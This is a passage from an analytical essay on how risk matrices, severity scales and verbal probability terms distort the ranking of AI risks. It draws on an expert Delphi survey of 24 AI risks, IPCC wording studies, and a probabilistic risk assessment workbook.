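Colours can also distort decisions. A leaflet from Cambridge University's Winton Centre, where Sutherland and colleagues did their research, reports that people prefer reductions that change a risk's colour to those that don't, and that highly numerate people show this bias most. It recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform. Suppose two AI harms would each kill 50 people per event, and the colour changes at 0.1 events a year. Reducing the first from 0.11 to 0.09 events a year would change its colour and save one life a year,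 while reducing the second from 0.09 to 0.02 would save 3.5 lives a year without changing its colour.

### The case for matrices

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts Cox's criticisms but thinks most of them apply only to people who use a matrix on its own. Talbot, who helped build risk-assessment software that includes a matrix tool, values matrices mainly for workshops, because they are quick, keep a group on track, and start arguments that can be more useful than the rating. He adds that it hardly matters whether a top-ten risk ranks third or fourth.

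This defence is reasonable when the errors are small. A team that needs to sort a hundred AI scenarios in an afternoon can't model each one, and it loses little if two similar risks swap places. But the defence is weak when multiplied scores produce a hundredfold error, which could keep a catastrophe out of the top ten. Adding and multiplying category numbers can also give different priorities, though Talbot says they give the same ones. In the labelling example, the frequent, mild harm ranks higher by addition, 6 to 5, and lower by multiplication, 5 to 6.

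Talbot agrees with Cox that the ratings alone shouldn't determine spending. He gives the example of a leaking pipe in an office kitchen, which is a low risk but still worth fixing because a plumber costs so little. A matrix doesn't show how much a safeguard would cost or how much harm it would prevent.

It is unclear whether discussing risks around a matrix leads to better decisions. Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that matrices improve risk management, though they accept that anything that gets people to discuss risks may be better than nothing. Krisper, citing the risk analyst Douglas Hubbard, suggests that the discussion may only make people feel they have achieved something. Vatanpour and colleagues would use matrices to start discussions but not to make decisions. A team could have the same discussion while writing down numerical estimates, which it could refer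 to later.

Another reply to Cox is that expected harm may not be the right standard. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that risk also depends on how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome. Someone who dreads catastrophes could reasonably rank a rare disaster above a frequent nuisance with the same expected harm. Wall reproduces a US Army matrix that could reflect such a preference, because it adds 0.4 times the likelihood number to 0.6 times the severity number. If each category covered a tenfold range, a tenfold rise in severity would count as much as a 32-fold rise in likelihood. But the Army gave no reason for the weights, and Wall objects that scores are meaningless unless they reflect the decision-maker's own preferences. This argument can't justify multiplying category numbers for AI catastrophes, because multiplying pushes the rarest disasters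 down the list.

### What tenfold bands can guarantee

A matrix with tenfold bands on both axes can rule out large errors if its users add the category numbers. Let likelihood category i run from a × 10ⁱ to a × 10ⁱ⁺¹, and severity category j from b × 10ʲ to b × 10ʲ⁺¹, where a and b are constants that fix where the scales start. Multiplying the lower limits together, and then the upper limits, shows that a risk with score s = i + j has an expected harm between

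ab × 10ˢ and ab × 10ˢ⁺²

Each score therefore covers a hundredfold range, and each extra point raises the whole range tenfold. For the bands in the first table:

| Score | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 to 10 |
| 6 | 1 to 100 |
| 7 | 10 to 1,000 |

The range for a score of 7 starts where the range for 5 ends. A risk that scores at least two points higher than another is always larger, but the ranges for scores one point apart overlap, so the order can be wrong. Harm A scored 5 and harm B scored 6, although A's expected harm was 8.1 deaths a year and B's was 1.2. Both values fall inside the overlap.

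When two risks' scores differ by one point, the lower-scoring risk can have almost ten times the expected harm of the other, but such errors should be uncommon. If risks are spread evenly within their bands on a scale of powers of ten, the lower-scoring risk is the larger one in 1 of 24 such pairs, or about 4%. Errors will be more common among risks whose expected harms are close together, which may be true of many AI risks if the frequent ones are mild and the rare ones severe. The matrix can't rank two risks with equal scores, even though their expected harms can differ by a factor of almost 100.

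Adding the band numbers would also have corrected the reversals among the blood infections. The TT virus, in the highest of six frequency bands and the lowest severity band, would have scored 7, while the two artificial infections that outranked it would each have scored 6. Vatanpour and colleagues used tenfold bands, so the reversals came from how they coloured the cells.

Levine (2012) argues in *Improving risk matrices* that matrices with logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the value, separate risks of very different sizes better. They also avoid having to rate every rare catastrophe "low". That requirement depended on a bottom row that reached zero, while the lowest band here goes down only to 0.0001 a year. An assessor can rate an event in that band "high" without breaking weak consistency if it kills at least a million people, because its expected harm is then at least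 100 deaths a year.

An organisation that turns the scores into levels, as the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment does with its own table, should give cells with the same score the same level. "Medium" should cover at least two scores. If it covered only one, a small rise in both likelihood and severity could add two points and take a risk straight from "low" to "high", as in the small hospital matrix.

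The guarantee holds for bands of any constant width, such as the fivefold bands in the UK register, as long as the width is the same on both axes. If the likelihood bands were fivefold and the severity bands tenfold, a difference of two could put the risks in the wrong order. An open-ended top category also breaks the guarantee, because "more than 10,000 deaths" could mean 20,000 or 20 million.

The assessors must also have put each risk in the right bands. If each likelihood could be off by one band, the errors for two risks could together change the difference between their scores by two points. The assessors would then need a difference of four points, not two, to be sure of the order.

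## How did the scale shape an expert ranking of 24 AI risks?

Assigning numbers to categories can distort a ranking even without a risk matrix. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each of 24 AI risks was likely to do by 2030. Ranking the risks by the experts' average severity level, by the probability of a catastrophe, and by what worries the experts most gives three different orders.

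### How the experts rated the risks

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates and then revise them, with three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied by risk, with 34 for environmental harm and 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. An expert who thought a risk would probably do minor harm but might kill millions could express both beliefs, which a single cell in a risk matrix doesn't allow. The experts did this once for "business as usual", with no new AI-specific safeguards, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The figures below are for business as usual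 unless otherwise stated.

A guide described each level for ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy and loss of privacy. For physical harm and financial loss, the levels were:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million |
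| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion–$10 trillion or more |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, told the experts to use the highest level that applied.

### Three rankings from one panel

Mean severity is the sum of the five level numbers, each multiplied by its probability. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for levels 1 to 5 has a mean of 2.55. The probability of catastrophe is the average number of points that experts put on level 5. For the third ranking, all the experts considered all 24 risks and picked the ones that concerned them most, up to three.

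| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe | Experts naming it a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | Not in the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Not in the top five |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misaligned goals or accidents. "Competitive dynamics" refers to developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems. "False information" covers errors that AI spreads unintentionally.

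These five risks have nearly the same mean severity. Dangerous capabilities score only about 1% higher than false information, but their probability of catastrophe is 1.7 times as high. This gap in probability is probably not just noise, since a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals puts it between 2 and 15 percentage points. But the half-point gap between dangerous capabilities and weapons is not meaningful.

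False information ranks fifth by mean severity but no higher than eighth by probability of catastrophe. The other four risks in the table have higher probabilities, as do AI misalignment (about 17%) and, according to figures in the trade news site PPC Land, environmental harm (17%) and governance failure (14%). Environmental harm therefore ranks below false information by severity but above it by probability, though few experts rated environmental harm.

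The third ranking differs even more. "Overreliance and unsafe use" came eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may respond to vivid risks outside their own field, or may care about harms that the severity guide doesn't capture. The definition of overreliance supports the second explanation. It includes emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties, but none of the guide's ten kinds of harm covers loneliness or dependence, so an expert could be very concerned about overreliance without the severity rating reflecting it.

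The catastrophe figures are also easy to misread. Experts distributed points across the levels and did not have to choose one, but *Delphi findings*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's own website for the project, describes the figures as the percentage of experts who "chose" catastrophic. An average of 21.5% could mean that every expert gave catastrophe about 21.5 points, or that a fifth of the panel gave it 80 and the rest gave it 7. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about such extreme outcomes, so the uneven split may be closer to the truth.

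### What a 1–5 average hides

The average treats the steps between severity levels as equal, even though each level covers far larger losses than the one below it. Moving one percentage point of probability from "negligible" to "minor" raises the mean by 0.01, and so does moving one point from "severe" to "catastrophic". If each level represents a loss near the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale ($1,000, $100,000, $10 million, $1 billion and $1 trillion), the first change adds about $1,000 to the expected loss and the second adds about $10 billion.

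Risks with the same mean severity can have very different expected losses. For example, a hypothetical risk with a 50% chance of substantial harm and a 50% chance of severe harm has a mean severity of 3.5 and an expected loss of about $0.5 billion. Another with a 75% chance of substantial harm and a 25% chance of catastrophe has the same mean severity but an expected loss of about $250 billion.

The mean is closer to an average order of magnitude. For dangerous capabilities, the mean of 3.49 converts to roughly $100 million. That figure fairly summarizes the middle of the experts' beliefs, but it leaves out almost all of the expected harm, which comes from catastrophes.

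Applying the same typical losses to the published results gives expected losses over five years. At $1 trillion per catastrophe, a 21.5% probability of catastrophe contributes $215 billion. The lower levels together contribute less than $1 billion, so ranking the risks by expected loss gives almost exactly the same order as ranking them by probability of catastrophe.

A harder test uses the values that favour the lower levels as much as the guide allows. It counts each catastrophe at its minimum of $100 billion and every other outcome at the top of its range, which is $10 billion for a severe one. The result then depends on the share of points given to "severe". For dangerous capabilities, the mean and the probability of catastrophe restrict that share to between 6% and 54%. The last column therefore gives the result as a range.

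| Risk | Mean severity | Expected loss at $1 trillion per catastrophe | Expected loss with values favouring lower levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | $215 billion | $22–27 billion |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | $210 billion | $22–27 billion |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | $180 billion | $19–24 billion |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | $166 billion | $18–23 billion |
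| False information | 3.44 | $128 billion | $15–19 billion |

Even in this test, dangerous capabilities have a larger expected loss than false information. Their near tie results from averaging scores on the 1–5 scale.

The dollar amounts are not very reliable, because they depend on the assumptions that every kind of catastrophe can be priced and that a catastrophe costs the same whichever risk causes it. If catastrophes from false information cost $2 trillion on average, and those from dangerous capabilities $1 trillion, false information would rank higher, at $256 billion against $215 billion. The top level has no upper limit, so the ratings don't show whether an expert was imagining a loss of $100 billion or the end of humanity.

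The risks also differ in how much safeguards help, which is hard to see from mean severity. Under pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell by a similar, modest amount for every risk, between 0.36 and 0.53 points. But the probability of catastrophe fell by more than half for competitive dynamics, from 16.6% to 7%, and only from 17% to 12% for environmental harm. If a catastrophe cost $1 trillion, the safeguards would reduce the expected loss by about $96 billion in the first case and $50 billion in the second.

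### One catastrophe every 21 years?

If catastrophes occur at a steady rate, a 21.5% chance of at least one from dangerous capabilities in five years implies a rate of −ln(0.785)/5, or 0.048 a year. That is one every 21 years on average. For false information, the rate is 0.027 a year, or one every 37 years.

These frequencies make the experts' claims easier to picture and perhaps harder to believe. They also only make sense if a catastrophe is an event that happens at a particular time. But the experts were asked how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years", which could mean one disaster or the total of many small losses. Some evidently added up losses. One wrote that pragmatic measures would struggle to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, which over five years comes to $100 billion, the threshold for catastrophe. Another, quoted by PPC Land, reached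 the "substantial" level by adding up the lost wages of 200 graphic designers.

Describing a risk as one event every so many years makes sense for an engineered pandemic, but not for job losses that build up gradually. For those, an assessor would do better to estimate the yearly loss directly. The ranking puts both kinds of harm on one scale, so 15% may mean either a small chance of a sudden disaster or doubt about whether a steady cost will reach $100 billion.

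Combining the estimates causes a different problem. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference. They did not ask about the joint probability, and they think catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. If the other catastrophes occurred only alongside the most likely one, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%, the largest single figure. The categories also overlap. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so adding the expected losses for those two categories would count some disasters twice.

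The ratings are therefore compatible with an overall probability of 21.5%, 85% or something still higher. An extra question about the chance of at least one AI catastrophe would have narrowed this range. It would also have let the experts notice if their separate answers implied a total they didn't believe.

### Where "catastrophic" begins

In the pilot survey, a loss above $10 billion counted as catastrophic. Six people tested the questions while thinking aloud, and they found that threshold too low because estimates of the damage from some risks already exceeded it. Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion, which also fits earlier research on global catastrophes.

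The change was reasonable, but the headline result depends heavily on the threshold. With the lower threshold, a harm that steadily costs $15 billion a year would be catastrophic almost by definition, and criminal uses of AI might have risen towards the top of the ranking. With the higher one, the same harm comes to $75 billion over five years and falls into a gap between "severe", which still ends at $10 billion, and "catastrophic". An expert who expected a loss of $75 billion had to round it up or down. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap and caution that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks across the 10% line.

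The levels also don't match across kinds of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", starts at $100 billion or 1 million deaths, which values each death at $100,000. The "severe" level ends at $10 billion or 1 million deaths, which values each death at $10,000. At the "substantial" level, one casualty is equivalent to about $1 million. A harm that costs money can therefore reach a high level much more easily than one that kills people. For example, the guide would rate an AI failure in financial markets that cost $150 billion and killed nobody as catastrophic, but an AI-enabled epidemic that killed 900,000 people and cost $9 billion as only severe.

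Intangible harms are even harder to place on the same scale. Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian "lock-in", meaning a dictatorship that cannot be removed, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The guide's "severe" level includes both mass deaths and a privacy breach affecting more than 1 million people. Breaches of that size are common, so an expert who followed the instruction to use the highest applicable level would have to rate some privacy risks at least severe, even if the victims lost little.

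A risk can also score low because the guide doesn't cover the kind of harm involved. One of the 24 risks was the welfare of AI systems, but none of the guide's ten kinds of harm included harm to an AI. Experts were instructed to adapt the column on human rights, and several found this difficult. Saeri and colleagues left the risk out of their main charts and asked readers not to take its low rating to mean the risk is unimportant.

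### Did the five levels affect the probabilities?

The probabilities people give can depend on how many options they see. Someone asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week might start from one-half, because it either will or won't be, or from one-seventh, because the week has seven days. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's answers are biased towards equal probabilities for the categories the questioner offers. They suggest that people start with equal probabilities and then adjust too little.

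A replication of related experiments, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, mostly succeeded, though the effects were weaker and some tests gave no consistent support. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) found in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* that such anchoring persisted even in carefully designed questionnaires, and they proposed correcting the answers afterwards with a statistical model.

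Whether this happened in the AI study is only a hypothesis, since nobody has tested it on the panel. With five levels, an even spread gives each level 20%, including catastrophe. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, treat a stated probability as a mixture of the person's real support for an event and an even spread. A simple version for five levels is

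p = (1 − w) × b + w × 20%

where p is the stated probability, b is what the person would say without the bias, and w is the weight on the even spread. Suppose w is 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration. An expert who thought a catastrophe impossible would still give it 4%. Working backwards, a stated 5% would correspond to a belief of about 1.3%, and a stated 10% to 7.5%.

The bias would hardly affect the risks at the top. Correcting for it would move dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 21.9%, because their stated probability is already close to an even share. False information would fall from 12.8% to 11%, and the ratio between the two would rise from 1.7 to 2. The bias would make small risks look larger and all the risks look more alike, but it would not change their order if every group of experts had the same w. The order could change if experts who knew less about a risk leaned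 more on the even spread.

As the hypothesis would predict, all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even under pragmatic mitigations. That includes AI welfare, for which the guide offered no suitable anchor. People who don't know how to apply a set of categories have good reason to spread their points across them. But the 5% could also come from experts who sincerely think that AI systems could suffer on an enormous scale.

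There is also reason to expect a small effect. Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, and these experts rated only risks they claimed to know. However, they also found the bias among leading experts in decision analysis, who should be better than most at this kind of question.

A future survey could easily test the hypothesis by splitting the top level in two for half of the panel, for example into 1 million to 10 million deaths and more than 10 million. If the experts have firm beliefs, the total for catastrophe should stay the same. If w is 0.2, the even spread would contribute 6.7 points to that total instead of 4.

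### Why tournament forecasts are so much lower

Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. Their own panel's 21.5% is about 60 times the upper figure and more than 2,000 times the lower one.

Part of the gap between the survey's 21.5% and the tournament forecasts comes from their different definitions. The tournament forecast that Saeri and colleagues use for comparison required about 800 million deaths, while their own survey required 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as global democratic collapse. How much the definitions explain depends on how quickly probability falls as the death toll rises. If every tenfold increase in deaths halved the probability, raising the threshold from 1 million to 800 million would reduce 21.5% to about 2.9%, still eight times the highest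 tournament figure. If every tenfold increase cut the probability to a quarter, the result would be about 0.4%, and the definitions would explain nearly all of the gap.

However, the 21.5% covers only one of 24 risks, while the tournaments asked about AI as a whole. A catastrophe from any source should be at least as likely as a catastrophe from one source, so comparing estimates with the same scope would widen the gap.

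The two groups also differed. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk without requiring a record of accurate forecasts, and they acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. Of the 826 people they could track from invitation to completion, 20% took part. But forecasters in the best-known tournament, held in 2022, underestimated AI progress, so the lower numbers aren't automatically trustworthy either.

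Saeri and colleagues also write that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. They cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That question's threshold is a thousand times lower than the panel's for deaths and twice as high for financial losses, so agreement with it is weak support for the panel's figures.

The researchers describe the results with varying confidence. In a footnote, they call the percentages summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks. In their discussion, they write that many risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That comparison matters only if the 10% is roughly right as a forecast. Peter Slattery, one of the core team, took the more modest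 view in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. He told Burnham that the researchers were identifying what experts think deserves attention now, and were not claiming that the harms would definitely happen.

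## Can verbal and numerical scales be mixed in one assessment?

An assessor may have a log of AI-assisted frauds, an expert's band for the chance of a hospital shutdown, and only a colleague's "very unlikely" for an engineered epidemic. She can list all three in one assessment, but she can compare them only if each entry has a numerical range and a stated period. People mix scales in three main ways:

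- They print numbers beside words, as in "unlikely (less than 33%)".
- They divide probability into numerical bands and give each band a name or code.
- They keep a single register, or list of risks, and use different scales for different risks.

### Numbers beside words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) includes its table of official probability ranges in every report. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how much the table helps readers. They showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the 2007 IPCC report and asked for their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also open the table with a click, and the rest saw a numerical range next to each probability term.

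The table helped only a little. For the four main terms, volunteers' ranges fell entirely within the official range 6% of the time without the table and 13.5% of the time with it. Numbers in the sentence worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The median estimates also moved:

| Term | Official range | Median without numbers in the sentence | Median with numbers |
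|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When readers saw only the words, the typical reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. When they also saw the numerical range, more than half still put "very unlikely" above 10%, which contradicted that range. The wording of the sentences may partly explain these results. One of the three "very unlikely" sentences and two of the three "unlikely" ones were about something *not* happening, and a reader who lost track of the double negative would have given the probability of the opposite event.

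A later survey repeated the comparison in 17 languages and collected almost 11,000 valid responses. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, gives the share of estimates that agreed with the official ranges:

| Term | With the table available | With numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
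| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

Adding numbers to verbal likelihood terms raised agreement on their meaning from 27% to 40% overall, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Agreement roughly doubled for "very likely" and "very unlikely", and the latter is the kind of term AI assessors use most. Wintle and colleagues found the same pattern with US intelligence terms. The numbers also made interpretations more similar across languages, which would be useful to a body like the EU's AI Office.

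Budescu thinks part of the trouble is that the IPCC's ranges don't match ordinary usage. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) set new limits based on what people say they mean by the words. Budescu reports that limits derived from American answers matched about 40% of Australian and British readers' interpretations, compared with 26% for the IPCC's limits. Setting limits this way is sensible when writing for the public, but it makes the words less useful for assessing the risk of AI catastrophes. People use "very unlikely" for probabilities well above 10%, so a range that fits their usage would group together risks that differ even more in size.

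Budescu's other proposal suits AI better. He would print a range every time a word appears and let authors narrow it when they know more, for example to "likely (65%–75%)". In the 2009 experiment, readers who saw narrow ranges gave "very likely" a range 11 percentage points wide on average, compared with 23 for those who saw the official ranges. An AI developer could write "very unlikely (0.01%–0.1% over five years)". The word gives a general impression, and anyone who needs to calculate can use the numbers.

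The choice of word may still matter when a number appears beside it. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025) suggests that the IPCC's negative terms for low probabilities may lead people to doubt the evidence and the scientific consensus. If so, "a small chance (1%–5%)" would be less likely to raise such doubts than "unlikely (1%–5%)".

Numbers can't fix a vague description of the event. A 5% chance of "serious disruption to hospitals" could mean a 5% chance of an hour's outage or of a month's. Volunteers in the 2009 experiment gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues suspect the vagueness of the first event contributed, though the events also differ in other ways.

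### Tenfold bands with codes

The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research organisation, bases its assessments on bands. Its framework, Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) for AI, comes as a spreadsheet workbook first released in October 2024. Assessors describe how a feature of an AI system could lead to harm, estimate the probability of each step, and then give the whole scenario a likelihood level and a severity level. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

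Likelihood level 8 covers probabilities from 10% to 100%, level 7 covers 1% to 10%, and so on down to level 1, which has a lower limit of 1 in 100 million. The scale therefore separates a 1 in 200 chance (level 6) from a 1 in 200,000 chance (level 3), while official word tables put both in the same category. Level 0 is for events rarer than 1 in a trillion, so no level covers probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. This gap probably causes little trouble, because few assessors will have evidence for probabilities that small.

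The six severity levels have names, from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic". They start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. The Center got these limits by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55), because it wanted the steps to grow as harms spread through society. The lowest band is therefore 20 times as wide as its starting value and the fifth is 143 times as wide. The guarantee for matrices with equal logarithmic bands does not apply, as the seven combinations that receive a risk level of 4 show:

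| Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 1 | 1–20 | 0.1–20 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1–20 | 0.01–2 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 20–700 | 0.02–7 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 700–40,000 | 0.07–40 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 40,000–3.5 million | 0.4–350 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 40,000–3.5 million | 0.04–35 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3.5–500 million | 0.035–50 |

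A level 4 risk can therefore have anywhere from 0.01 to 350 expected deaths over the assessment period, a 35,000-fold range. The geometric midpoints of the seven cells span a narrower range, from about 0.14 to 12 expected deaths.

Rank reversals can occur even between risks three levels apart. A 10% chance of 700 deaths is at level 7 and has 70 expected deaths, while a chance of just under 1 in 10,000 of killing almost 3.5 million people is at level 4 and has nearly 350. A level 4 risk can't exceed a level 8 risk in this way, because every risk at level 8 has at least 4,000 expected deaths.

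Some of the severity thresholds look like typing errors. At levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, the damage threshold equals $10 million per death. Level 4 starts at 40,000 deaths or $40 billion, which is only $1 million per death. The Center probably meant $400 billion, because one of its examples of a level 4 harm involves losses of $500 billion. The threshold for long-term unemployment rises to 12 million people at level 4 and then falls to 15,000 at level 5. An assessor who followed these thresholds literally could put a financial or employment risk at the wrong level.

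The Center gives everyday examples to help assessors choose a likelihood level. Seven of those in its 2025 description of the framework involve coins, dice or cards, so anyone can calculate the odds. Four are in the wrong band:

| Example | Band it illustrates | Actual odds |
|---|---|---|
| Seven heads in a row | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 128 |
| A double six three times in a row | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 46,656 |
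| A straight flush on the first deal | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 72,193 |
| Four of a kind | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4,165 |

Seven heads in a row narrowly misses its band, but the double sixes are two levels too high. The poker hands are in the wrong order, because four of a kind illustrates the less likely band but is about 17 times as likely as a straight flush. According to the Center's PRA for AI project site, inconsistent probability estimates are among the framework's weaknesses, and predefined examples might anchor assessors' thinking. Examples in the wrong bands would make both problems worse.

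The examples also mix units. The coin toss has a probability per attempt, while the Center's lightning strike has a probability per year. The workbook asks for the probability over the whole assessment period, such as one year or five. Suppose each attack on a hospital network has a 1% chance of success and criminals attack 50 times during the period. The chance of at least one success is 39%, which belongs at level 8. An assessor who considered a single attack, as with a coin toss, would choose a lower level.

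Bands also widen when assessors multiply them. If a scenario has three steps and the assessor records only that each is at level 8, the product could range from 0.1% to 100%, which covers three levels. The assessor should instead estimate a probability for each step, multiply those, and choose a band only at the end.

### Different scales for different risks

The 2023 edition of the UK's National Risk Register gave the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but of malicious acts over two. The shorter period makes sense for attacks because attackers' plans can change quickly. But a 4% chance over two years equals 9.7% over five if the rate is steady, so an attack listed at 4% is more likely than an accident listed at 4% over the same period.

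Switzerland's 2020 national risk analysis separated the two more strictly. It estimated how often natural and technical disasters occur, but rated deliberate attacks by "plausibility" and plotted them on a separate diagram. This makes readers less likely to compare an attack with a flood by mistake, but it doesn't help them choose which to prepare for.

This division is awkward for AI because deliberate misuse and accidental failure can cause the same harm. A hospital network might shut down because criminals used an AI model or because the hospital's own AI system failed, and a government would need to know which was more likely. The 2023 UK register avoided this comparison by listing AI among "chronic" risks, long-term problems that it left off its matrix of likelihood and impact.

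A 2025 meeting at the University of Oxford considered how to combine scales for AI risks specifically. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) reports the meeting's advice on sorting AI systems into tiers, each with safeguards that developers must apply. It recommends estimating likelihood and severity numerically wherever modelling is possible. Its main example is cybersecurity, where analysts can start from incident reports and small AI-enabled attacks will probably come before large ones.

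For other risks, they think numerical estimates would have unacceptably large error bars. They find the severity of losing control of an AI system hard to estimate, and consider damage to the information environment "inherently qualitative". For these risks, assessors should instead write a set of representative scenarios. A scenario that has fully come true would be in the top tier, and one that has partly come true in a lower tier. If assessors can't write scenarios either, they should base the assessment on what the AI system can do.

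The recommendation is practical, but the tiers don't measure the same thing. A numerical tier describes expected harm, while a scenario tier describes how much of a harm has already appeared. Placing a cyber risk and a risk to public debate in tier 3 therefore doesn't show that they are equally large. The shared tier can still be useful for deciding how to respond, because the developer commits to treating both risks equally seriously. It would be misleading only if someone counted the systems in each tier and treated the counts as a measure of total risk.

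Caputo and colleagues also recommend safety buffers, which are larger where measurements are less certain or harms more severe. If the limit is 0.02 hospital shutdowns a year and estimates are often wrong by a factor of three, a regulator could treat any estimate above about 0.007 as over the limit. This method works for numbers with a known margin of error. For a rating of "low", the regulator can demand stronger evidence but can't calculate a buffer.

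Lohn offers a way to record weak evidence beside strong evidence. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, and an analyst considers the expert only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies the 20% and the remaining 80% by 0.3, which gives 6% and 24%, and records the other 70% as ignorance. The probability is still 20% (6/30), but Belief falls from 20% to 6%, and Plausibility, which includes the ignorance, rises from 20% to 76%. A risk register with columns for Belief and Plausibility would distinguish this 20% from one based on years of incident data. However, the analyst has to judge the expert's reliability, and Lohn's 30% is only an illustration.

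### Errors in converting between scales

Some assessors replace a word with the midpoint of its official range so that they can calculate with it. The result depends on which table they use. "Unlikely" becomes 32.5% under the US intelligence table and 16.5% under the IPCC's. The error is much larger for rare catastrophes. The midpoint of the UK's "remote chance" is 2.5%, so using it for a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing a million people would raise the expected deaths from 5 to 25,000.

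Midpoints are less dangerous when a band's lower limit is above zero. The middle of a 1–10% band is 5.5% on a linear scale and 3.2% on a logarithmic one, so the choice of scale changes the answer by less than a factor of two. Keeping both ends of the band is still better, because a midpoint alone looks like an estimate that somebody made.

Multiplying a real frequency by an ordinal severity code can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose frauds costing €5,000 each happen 40 times a year and have severity code 1, while a catastrophe costing €10 billion happens 0.01 times a year and has code 5. The products are 40 and 0.05, so fraud appears 800 times as serious. But the expected cost is €200,000 a year for fraud and €100 million a year for the catastrophe, which makes the catastrophe 500 times as serious. A precise frequency doesn't prevent this error, because the catastrophe's severity code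 is only 5 times that of a fraud, while its cost is 2 million times as high.

An assessment can also mix cautious estimates with best guesses. When a team using the Center's workbook still disagrees after discussion, it keeps the highest estimate to avoid understating risks. This is reasonable within one assessment, but if someone copies the result into a register of median estimates from other sources, the workbook's risks will look larger than the others partly because of this rule.

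Software can hide a conversion from words to numbers inside a formula. Wiser Human, an AI safety organisation, built a simulation that turns judgements about an AI model into a probability of losing control of it. The inputs are statements of the form "I am x% confident that the probability is between y% and z%". Wiser Human used estimates published by Google DeepMind for the inputs about dangerous capabilities and chose its own illustrative values for those about protective measures. Each input also has a weight between 0 and 1 for its importance.

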